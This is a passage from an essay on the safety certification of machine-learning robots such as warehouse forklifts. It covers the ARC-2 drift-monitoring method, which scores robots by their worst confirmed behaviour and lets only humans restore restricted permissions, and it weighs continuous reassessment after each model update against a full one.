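Eide and Holt build a complete method around this kind of monitoring. ARC-2 does not simply retest the parts that somebody has changed. It measures how far a robot has moved from the state in which it was certified, and starts a new evaluation when the distance becomes too large. If *B* is the set of certified states and *S*(*t*) is the robot's state at time *t*, the distance is

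Δ(*t*) = inf ‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖, taken over all *b* in *B*.

A robot's departure from what was certified can be measured as the distance between its current state and the nearest certified state, which is zero while the robot stays inside the certified region. The state covers the model, the robot's tested abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. If the model, abilities or performance change too much, the robot is allowed to do less until somebody has evaluated it again. If the surroundings change too much, the certification no longer fits, so the operator has to recertify the robot or redefine where it may work.

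The method uses the worst confirmed behaviour instead of the average. Eide and Holt compare two robots scored on a scale from 0 to 1. One averages 0.85 but once dropped to 0.20, and the other always scores 0.60. They argue that an average hides this difference in risk. A single bad reading does not count until a repeat or other evidence confirms it. Otherwise, occasional sensor faults would gradually remove all the robot's permissions.

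A confirmed deviation automatically restricts what the robot may do, but only a human can expand it. A restriction need not stop the robot immediately. For example, a robot that is lifting a patient out of bed should first put the patient down safely.

The formula is hard to use when changes are measured in different units. Suppose a forklift is certified for up to three encounters an hour and up to 2.6 misses per 1,000 images. At one site it has five encounters an hour, and at another it has 4.6 misses per 1,000 images. Both values are 2 above their limits, but because the units differ, the engineer cannot use the formula to determine which site is further from the certified state. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not fully specified the distance and that in practice engineers would have to monitor a set of separate measurements.

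There is also no evidence yet that the method works. Eide and Holt present no trials on real or simulated robots, no error rates for the alarms and no tested thresholds, and they describe this as the most important gap. They leave open whether the mechanism that restricts the robot needs a SIL.

ARC-2 would also be a poor substitute for the comparison before release, since a detector that has become worse at recognising crouching workers might show no deviation until it had missed several of them in a warehouse. The idea that a changed environment can invalidate a certificate is more immediately useful, because a manufacturer can apply it to a new warehouse without the formula.

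A related approach is the dynamic safety case, in which the assurance argument changes along with the product. Each claim is linked to its evidence and to the versions that the evidence covers. When a truck receives a new parameter file, software can mark the old detection tests as out of date. Results from operation can also be added to the argument as new evidence. Locherer and colleagues suggest that developers could update the technical documentation automatically in this way. Software can find a missing test report quite reliably, but it cannot determine whether a report supports the claim or detect an assumption that nobody wrote down.

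### Continuous reassessment or a full one for each version?

Supporters of a full reassessment can point out that training makes all the parts of a network depend on one another, so any selection of tests may leave out one that would have failed. A full assessment also gives everyone a definite version to refer to, and an independent assessor decides what to examine. In continuous reassessment, the manufacturer usually makes that decision about its own product, and some of the evidence comes from people who are already exposed to the new version.

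The main argument on the other side is time. A team that stages 100 encounters a day would need 120 days for 12,000 cases, longer than the three months between updates. During that time, the trucks would keep missing workers in winter jackets even though a better detector was ready. CERRE warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. A single certificate also cannot cover changes at the customer's site, which continuous monitoring may reveal.

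It is probably best to repeat different parts of the assessment after different kinds of change. Every new parameter file needs the full set of detection tests, because the entanglement argument is correct within the network. Replaying recorded encounters makes this practical as long as the camera stays the same. The argument does not extend to the brakes or the camera's failure rate, so testing those again after every retraining would take time without making anybody safer. A new camera or a very different warehouse justifies a much larger reassessment, including new staged encounters.

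The whole system still needs a full assessment from time to time, if only to find effects that nobody traced. The five-year limit on the type-examination certificate provides a natural deadline. But a detector with four updates a year would change twenty times in that period, so an earlier review after a fixed number of updates would be safer. Any choice of that number is a guess at present, because nobody seems to have measured how often a partial reassessment misses a problem that a full one would have found.
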